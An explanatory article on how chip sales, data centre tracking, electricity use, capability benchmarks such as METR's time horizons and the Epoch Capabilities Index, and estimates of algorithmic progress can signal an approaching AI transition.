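# Computing power, investment and economic data as signs of an approaching AI transition

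## What is an AI transition, and what would count as a sign that one is near?

An AI transition is the shift to an economy in which artificial intelligence can do most of the work that people now do, including scientific research. No country has gone through one, and informed people disagree about whether it is a few years away, several decades away or not coming at all. Economists use related terms. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability of AI systems to perform every task that humans can perform. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a regularly updated set of economic series, defines "transformative AI" by its effects, as an economic change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution that happens in far less time. An AI system in a laboratory could meet the first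 definition before any economic statistic changed, but the second would be met only once the economy had changed.

The crunch period is the shorter stretch of months or years around the arrival of roughly human-level AI, when decisions about its safety matter most. Developers want to recognise it because some of their precautions are due when AI reaches a certain level of capability, not on a set date. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set one such threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. If it realises six months late that it has crossed the threshold, it may have gone six months without those protections.

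Governments need even more notice, since laws and inspectorates take time to set up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026, requirements for independent audits of AI were still being developed in state laws, White House agreements and Congress, and outside evaluators had only the access that company policy allowed. False alarms also do harm, because a government that has used up its authority on one emergency will find it harder to declare another.

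Even people who fear the worst disagree about the date. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving AI in a fast loop) in 2027, but describes the consensus in that community as a few years rather than a few months. Much of the alarm came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, judged that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is why people are interested in chip sales, capital spending, revenue and jobs. These figures are only indirect evidence of progress inside the laboratory, but no AI developer can withhold all of them.

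### From chips to national output

Manufacturers make AI processors and memory. Cloud companies and AI developers install them in data centres and use them to train new models, run experiments from which researchers learn how to train the next ones, and answer everyday users' requests. Developers earn revenue by selling this last service as products. Firms adopt the products, slowly rearrange their work, and may then hire differently. Output per worker, and eventually national output, changes last. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sort public indicators in much the same order, reasoning that earlier general-purpose technologies followed it.

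| Link in the chain | What outsiders can follow |
|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Chip makers' sales; Korean export prices for memory; US semiconductor production |
| Data centres | Technology companies' capital expenditure (capex: spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers); Census Bureau figures on data centre construction; electricity generation |
| Training, experiments, everyday use | Estimates of the computing power used in training; capability tests; the prices developers charge |
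| Products and revenue | Developers' reported or leaked revenue |
| Adoption | The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses |
| Jobs | Unemployment by age; vacancies and layoffs in exposed industries |
| National output | Growth in output and productivity; the share of income that goes to owners of capital |

The third row matters most for a crunch, but outsiders see the least of it. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is being used to train a model, run experiments or serve customers. The chain is also circular, because revenue and the hope of revenue fund the next round of chips. Interest rates and share prices have no row because they move when investors change their minds, which could happen before the first chip order or long after the crunch has begun.

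### Timing, likelihood and attribution

Some indicators move earlier than others. Data centre construction is a leading indicator because builders put up the shell before anyone installs the computers. Productivity is a lagging indicator. Soto and colleagues note that measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose to track direct economic effects rather than what it calls "more leading, speculative indicators", so its evidence is firmer but gives later warning. Delays in publishing official data make the lagging figures even later.

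Then there is likelihood: how much more probable is the observation if a crunch is near than if it is not? An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that a crunch is near. Suppose also that a boom in AI spending has a probability of 0.9 if it is near, and of 0.6 if it is not, because companies would also build heavily for an ordinary profitable product, or out of fear of their rivals. The boom comes. By Bayes' rule,

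$$P(\text{near}\mid\text{boom})=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.6\times 0.9}=\frac{0.09}{0.63}\approx 0.14.$$

So a spectacular boom raises the observer's estimate from 10% to about 14%. The change depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 1.5, not on the size of the boom. If the chance of a boom without a crunch were 0.1, the same observation would raise the estimate to 50%. With the original numbers, the absence of a boom would be more informative, because it would cut the estimate to under 3%.

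Two independent signs with a ratio of 1.5 each would take the observer to 20%. But chip sales and data centre spending are largely the same dollars, counted once by the seller and once by the buyer, so it is a mistake to count them as two independent signs.

Attribution means establishing whether AI caused the change. The capex of large technology companies includes spending unrelated to AI and, as Soto and colleagues point out, increasingly leaves out the data centres those companies lease. National figures on computer investment include ordinary office machines. One remedy is to extend the trend from before 2023 and attribute all investment above it to AI, but this works less well each year as other changes also affect investment. Productivity changes are similarly hard to attribute because the industries most exposed to AI, which are information, finance and professional services, may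 have been on a different path anyway.

A spending boom can be due entirely to AI and still be weak evidence that a transition is near. The people spending the money may be wrong about what they will get, so the boom could be almost as likely without a coming transition as with one.

### Two routes to a transition

AI might spread through the whole economy task by task. Korinek and Suh model this by breaking work into small tasks and ranking them by complexity $i$, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs for the task. An automation index $I$ marks how far machines have got:

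$$y(i)=\begin{cases}k(i)+\ell(i) & \text{if } i<I\\ \ell(i) & \text{if } i\ge I\end{cases}$$

Here $y(i)$ is the amount of a task that gets done, and $k(i)$ and $\ell(i)$ are the capital and labour used to do it. Either machines or people can do the tasks below the index, but only people can do those above it. Because the tasks complement one another, the ones that still need people limit total output and keep labour scarce. With a fixed stock of capital, wages therefore rise as automation begins. Past a certain point, which comes *before* machines can do everything, labour stops being scarce and wages fall steeply.

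In this model, wages rise before they drop, so rising pay is not a reliable sign that a drop won't come. Wages can also rise forever if there is a thick enough tail of ever more complex tasks. In the paper's two AGI scenarios, full automation takes 20 years or five, and the simulations show growth up to about ten times faster than business as usual. A transition of this kind would show up throughout the lower half of the table, in adoption, hiring, wages and output.

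On the other route, AI research is automated first. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which this compresses many years of progress into months. The workers affected are research staff at a handful of companies, too few to show up in national employment figures. Outsiders might notice more demand for computing power and faster gains in capability scores, and perhaps nothing else until late. The direct evidence is internal to the companies, but OpenAI chose to publish some. Its *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, put the median researcher's daily use of AI agents at $2,400 in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month.

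Stable labour statistics are therefore decent evidence that broad automation has not got far, but very weak evidence about whether a transition through automated AI research is near. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks. A forecast of "2027" may refer to either, so forecasts need the same care.

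### Measuring capability: METR's time horizon

To judge whether an economic figure leads or lags AI progress, we need a measure of what AI systems can do. The best known is METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve of the agent's success against human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

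GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the figure does not mean that it has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. Nor does it mean that the model works for that long.

Horizons have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. By May 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. At the stricter 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was about 4 hours,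 according to a chart reproduced by the technology writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, where they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

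The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate can still mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would appear to speed up even if they weren't improving any faster.

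A larger worry is that the tasks leave out parts of real office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart as a forecast that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR also rejects that reading, because its tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, and its human testers have about as much context as a new hire.

Naam tries to measure the gap. From data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work, he estimates an 80% horizon of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the benchmark trend implies horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is this large partly because he uses an 80% success rate. OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, which suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two hours. A constant 33-fold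 gap would also mean that real research work lags the benchmark by only about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more serious, because if he is right, the benchmark overstates the speed of change as well as the level.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure does not depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models released years apart can still be compared after the older tests have become too easy. An ECI value can be interpreted only through fitted curves, which show what score a model at that level should get on each benchmark.

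Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. The two measures agree fairly well on pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. But both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement doesn't prove that either tracks messier work.

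Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, lists a top score of 174 for November 2026, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A trend of 14 points a year from the first reasoning model, o1-mini, would have reached about 167 by then, so the new score is roughly half a year ahead. This may be the start of faster improvement, but seven points is a small gap on this scale. Epoch's refits can shift old scores by a few points, and its uncertainty range for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is about seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4.

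## How much of the world's AI computing power can outsiders measure?

Outsiders can estimate the world's total AI computing power to within a factor of about two, and can trace a little under half of it to particular sites. They know much less about who is using it, and very little about what it is used for.

The world's total AI computing power can be counted because so few companies make the necessary hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how countries could enforce an agreement limiting AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Nearly every AI chip therefore appears in the accounts of a handful of companies.

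AI chips vary widely in speed, so analysts count them in "H100-equivalents". Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance often differs.

### Chip sales

Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each model Nvidia has sold from the revenue Nvidia reports for computing products and from prices given by analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges for its estimates, most of which span a factor of about two. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, whose Trainium chips have attracted little analyst coverage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by the start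 of 2026. Epoch AI finds that this stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and that Nvidia chips account for over 60% of it.

Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) accounted for $60.1 billion of this. Epoch AI assumes that servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that price, Nvidia's sales for the quarter would equip roughly 4 GW of data centres. Epoch AI also assumes that chips begin operating about three months after they are sold.

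Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers are an even earlier sign. These commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then $390 billion over three successive quarters, and Nvidia expects to use $203 billion of the total in its next fiscal year. But the company attributed the latest jump mainly to multi-year memory contracts, so some of the rise may be a precaution against a memory shortage. Nvidia's figures also give little information about China. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter assumes no data centre computing sales there.

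Trade data are a rough check on these numbers, better for confirming a boom than for measuring computing power. Korean export prices respond to AI demand because, as Soto and colleagues note, Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. But prices can also rise because a factory is behind schedule. American import figures show surges in computer equipment but don't separate AI servers from other machines.

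### Data centres from above

Sales figures don't show where the chips went, so Epoch AI looks for the data centres that house them. It follows up news reports and company announcements, then buys satellite images and searches local permit databases. Unlike warehouses, AI data centres have rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Companies usually need an air quality permit for the diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and capacity and sometimes includes the building plans.

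Cooling equipment is the main clue to a site's size, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database gives the conversion:

$$\text{IT power}=\frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit}\times\text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

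IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, however, they mistook one type of cooler for another and calculated 1.5 GW for a building far too small for that capacity. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model can't cover them. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method lacks detail on how to interpret the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

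Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November 2026. The table below adds Epoch AI's estimates of computing power and a Chinese site from its *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last column is the second column divided by the third.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing power (thousand H100-equivalents) | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
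|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019 | 0.81 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769 | 0.83 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81 | 2.10 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third most computing capacity, because its Amazon chips do less computing per watt than recent Nvidia ones. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity. Power is therefore a poor guide to computing capacity unless one knows the chip type, which Epoch AI often has to infer from what the owner was buying at the time.

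On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total comes from the chip sales estimates, which are uncertain. Coverage has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier edition that covered 15%, and by September 2026 Epoch AI put coverage at 44%. Much of the growth in the database's total therefore comes from analysts finding more sites rather than from growth in the world's computing power.

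The largest machines are a better guide to growth rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, with data mostly from company announcements and existing lists. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, because companies used 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Power use doubled every year and hardware costs grew almost as quickly.

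Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, including about half of Meta's but none of Apple's. They captured a larger share of the systems that matter most for AI progress, with about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

More recent figures suggest faster growth. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for power at ten months. This may be a real acceleration, but Pilz and colleagues measured something slightly different. They fitted a trend to the top ten systems over six years, using 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's computing series covers only record holders over about two years and uses 8-bit arithmetic.

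### Electricity use

The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power capacity, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. Capacity is the most a site can draw, and average use is typically 60–80% of it. At that rate, the sites would use roughly 100 to 140 terawatt-hours in a year.

Working in the other direction, from electricity statistics to AI, is harder because national figures combine AI data centres with every other user of the grid. Large new connections can be detected, and Epoch AI has used announcements from MISO, an American grid operator, to find sites. But some developers generate their own power. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, where anyone watching only the Memphis grid would have missed them.

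Heat is a more direct sign that machines are running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes thermal images from the company SatVu that show which parts of a site are active. The machines in those images were mining Bitcoin, but an AI data centre would also look hot, so heat alone does not show which kind of computing a site is doing.

### From megawatts to a training run

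A power estimate can be turned into an estimate of how large a model a site could train. The original Colossus, also in Memphis, had 200,000 H100-class chips on about 300 MW in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is 1.5 kW per chip. If Colossus 2 used the same chips, its 946 MW would support

$$\frac{946{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.5\ \text{kW per chip}}\approx 630{,}000\ \text{chips}.$$

Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 40% of the theoretical maximum. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives

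$$630{,}000\times 10^{15}\times 0.4\times 8.64\times 10^{6}\approx 2\times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The first of several assumptions here is that the two power figures are comparable, which isn't strictly true because the 300 MW covers the whole site and the 946 MW covers only the computing equipment. The error is small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 1.45 kW of IT power for an H100, which would give about 650,000 chips.

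The choice of chip matters much more. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site uses newer Nvidia chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, which raises the estimate to nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips perform twice as fast. That would double the estimate to almost 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 40% figure might not hold at this scale or for 8-bit arithmetic. The calculation also assumes that one training run uses the entire site for 100 days, although three companies share it.

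The largest published estimate of the computing used in an actual training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even on the lowest of these figures, Colossus 2 could perform four times as much in 100 days.

The gap at Colossus 2 is very weak evidence that somebody is training a much larger model in secret. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. The gap does mean that a run several times larger than any published estimate could take place without new construction.

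### Who uses the chips, and for what

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use, and the contracts for particular sites are often secret.

OpenAI has disclosed that its total capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it also estimated the number from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when they give 384,000 and 506,000.

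The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, which has an interest in how its rival looks. By that figure Anthropic had about three quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, and keeps a wide margin of error.

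OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were at most about 12% of the world's stock. Total chip sales could mislead an observer who wants to know how fast the leading developers are gaining computing power, because most of the chips go elsewhere.

Almost no public evidence shows how developers split their chips between training, experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI infers from reported spending that most of Anthropic's 2025 computing budget went to research and training, but satellite images, permits and Nvidia's accounts would not confirm that or show when the split changed.

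### Small, foreign and hidden sites

Epoch AI concentrates on sites that will reach roughly 100 MW or more, and it warns that the many smaller ones could add up to significant computing power. Its coverage is also thinner outside the United States. Epoch AI also has data on who owns AI chips, with a separate *Methodology* (2026). It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group because it has seen no evidence of significant sales outside China, so the data don't show which Chinese companies own them.

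Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from earlier work that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI used sales records to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten say this leaves between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips with no known owner.

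There are enough untraced chips for a hidden training run as large as the largest published one. On the assumptions used for Colossus 2, a single 10 MW site would need about four years to match that run. Fifteen such sites, with about 150,000 chips in total, could do it in 100 days if their owner managed to train one model across all of them. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training over several locations more often, because enough power is becoming hard to find in one place. But most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into, and a secret project would also have to hide its staff, suppliers and electricity use.

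*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, such as whistleblowers, spies and interviews by inspectors, as highly feasible, and suggests monitoring power grids for unexplained demand. A government might avoid the grid by using its own reactors, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A satellite might also photograph an undeclared site without anyone realising what it was for, because the world already had around 500 data centres above 10 MW in 2023.

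These are estimates of what detection methods should be able to do, and the methods might do worse in a trial against someone actively trying to hide a site. Even so, a secret site the size of Colossus 2 looks implausible. Koopmanschap and Barten mainly worry that dangerous systems will need less computing power over time, until a site too small to detect can support one.

### How much warning construction gives

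Large sites start operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction begins, according to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Colossus 2 was faster. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building at the end of February 2025, and the first 239 MW appeared to be running by mid-October. The site reached 946 MW in June 2026, less than 16 months after work began.

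Observers can therefore expect between eight months and a few years of notice of a large site, though plans can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, but Epoch AI now expects that site to become the largest it tracks, at about 2.3 GW, in the second quarter of 2028. If the largest site's power kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, it would reach about 3.6 GW by then. Either growth will slow, or the largest site in 2028 will be one that Epoch AI doesn't yet track. Build times are short enough that construction of such a site may not have started.

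A developer can also get more computing power without building anything. In June 2026, Anthropic began using Colossus 2 through an agreement with SpaceXAI. Construction at the site, which was being built for another company, had first become visible in satellite images sixteen months earlier.

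## Does computing power still predict how capable AI systems are?

Among models that one developer builds with the same methods, those trained with more computing power are nearly always more capable. Training compute predicts capability much less reliably across developers or years, because methods improve and developers now use much of their computing power for work that isn't included in counts of training FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Chip counts therefore help outsiders judge which companies can build leading models, but they are a poor measure of what those models can do.

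### The case for compute

Language models learn by predicting text, and a quantity called the loss measures how badly they predict it. The loss falls smoothly as training compute (the total number of FLOP used to train a model) rises. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and a common form is

$$L(C)=L_0+aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an $\alpha$ of 0.093 in small models. At that value, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the loss above $L_0$, and another tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left. The returns are meagre but regular, so a developer can estimate the result of an expensive run from a series of cheap ones.

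In 2023, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* based a forecasting method on this regularity. The essay argued that compute was the most important factor in AI progress and that performance on broad tests would be fairly predictable over short periods. Data seemed less of a constraint, because making the best use of a growing compute budget requires data to grow only about half as fast. Better algorithms complicated the argument, since in fields such as chess engines they had contributed about as much as hardware. The essay tentatively suggested that faster hardware had allowed people to find and use better algorithms, because the similar contributions would otherwise be an odd coincidence.

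Some later evidence supports the framework. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* looks at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months in 2024, so they probably differ little in method. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was pre-trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-4, performed at least as well as the trend across Meta's models suggests.

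Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. The limits they fitted to older models held almost unchanged for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding the limits in mathematics.

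*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress among the leading models to compute. Over the period it studied, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute accounts for about four fifths of the combined increase. But the study also found that the compute needed for a given capability differed up to 61-fold between developers, so two companies with the same chips could produce models with very different capabilities.

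### Effective compute

Effective compute puts hardware and methods into one number:

$$\text{effective compute}=\text{physical compute}\times\text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces, relative to some starting date. If it triples, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what previously took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Despite the name, it includes gains from better training data.

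*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5-fold yearly growth from better hardware, 2.5-fold from larger investment and 3-fold from better algorithms to get about tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year and growth in efficiency at two- to sixfold. Together, those figures imply 10-fold to 30-fold growth a year, or 1,000-fold to 27,000-fold over three years. The whole range comes from the estimate of efficiency, which can't be measured from satellite images.

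### Three estimates of efficiency

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model relating performance to model size, training data and date. Their estimate covers only pre-training, where the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to threefold.

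Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, got about sixfold a year. They assume that a model's capability $C_m$ rises with the logarithm of its training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m=k\log F_m+b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. They estimated $k$ from families of models built with one recipe, where only compute differs, and then measured how fast $b$ rose among leading models. With $k=0.168$ and $b$ rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of

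$$e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6.$$

Only three model families, all Meta's, had enough data for an estimate. The estimates are fivefold a year for the original LLaMA models, fourfold for LLaMA 2 and twentyfold for LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 is so different, and until that is explained, the central figure of six is little more than an average of conflicting results.

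The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year when he averaged the lines, weighted by how much he trusted each one.

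The compute needed to reach a given capability level fell twofold a year at one level and nearly 30,000-fold at another. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, an inefficient model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, so the line greatly overstates how fast algorithms improved. When a commenter objected that Grok 3 and LLaMA 3.1 405B were driving the result, Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 44-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

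In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of both earlier studies, now guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures how quickly others can catch up by reproducing a capability that already exists. They have an advantage the pioneer lacked, because they can train on the existing model's output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives an old example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the model it imitated with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, so a 60-fold fall in the compute needed to copy a capability is weak evidence of how fast the best models will improve.

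Unlike the 2024 study, Scher also includes post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model for particular skills. Recent models may look efficient partly because developers tuned them to benchmarks, or because they compute for longer on each question.

All three estimates also rely on models that companies chose to build. Whitfill's *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows how those choices can bias the estimates. They are too low if the developers with the best algorithms in a given year also use the most compute, and too high if those developers use the least.

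Experiments avoid that problem, but so far they have been small. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it by only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han give several reasons for the gap from the usual figure of threefold a year, including that some improvements help only in much larger models.

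Gundlach and colleagues tested that possibility by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design, and by removing later refinements one by one. At the smallest scale, all the changes they tested combined made training only 7.9 times as efficient, but the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a total gain since 2012 of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms. The estimate's weak point is that it extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude.

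If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless we know what kind of model it is measured against. They give the example of a series of ever larger "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't grow compared with ordinary Transformers, because the models are twice as efficient as Transformers at every size.

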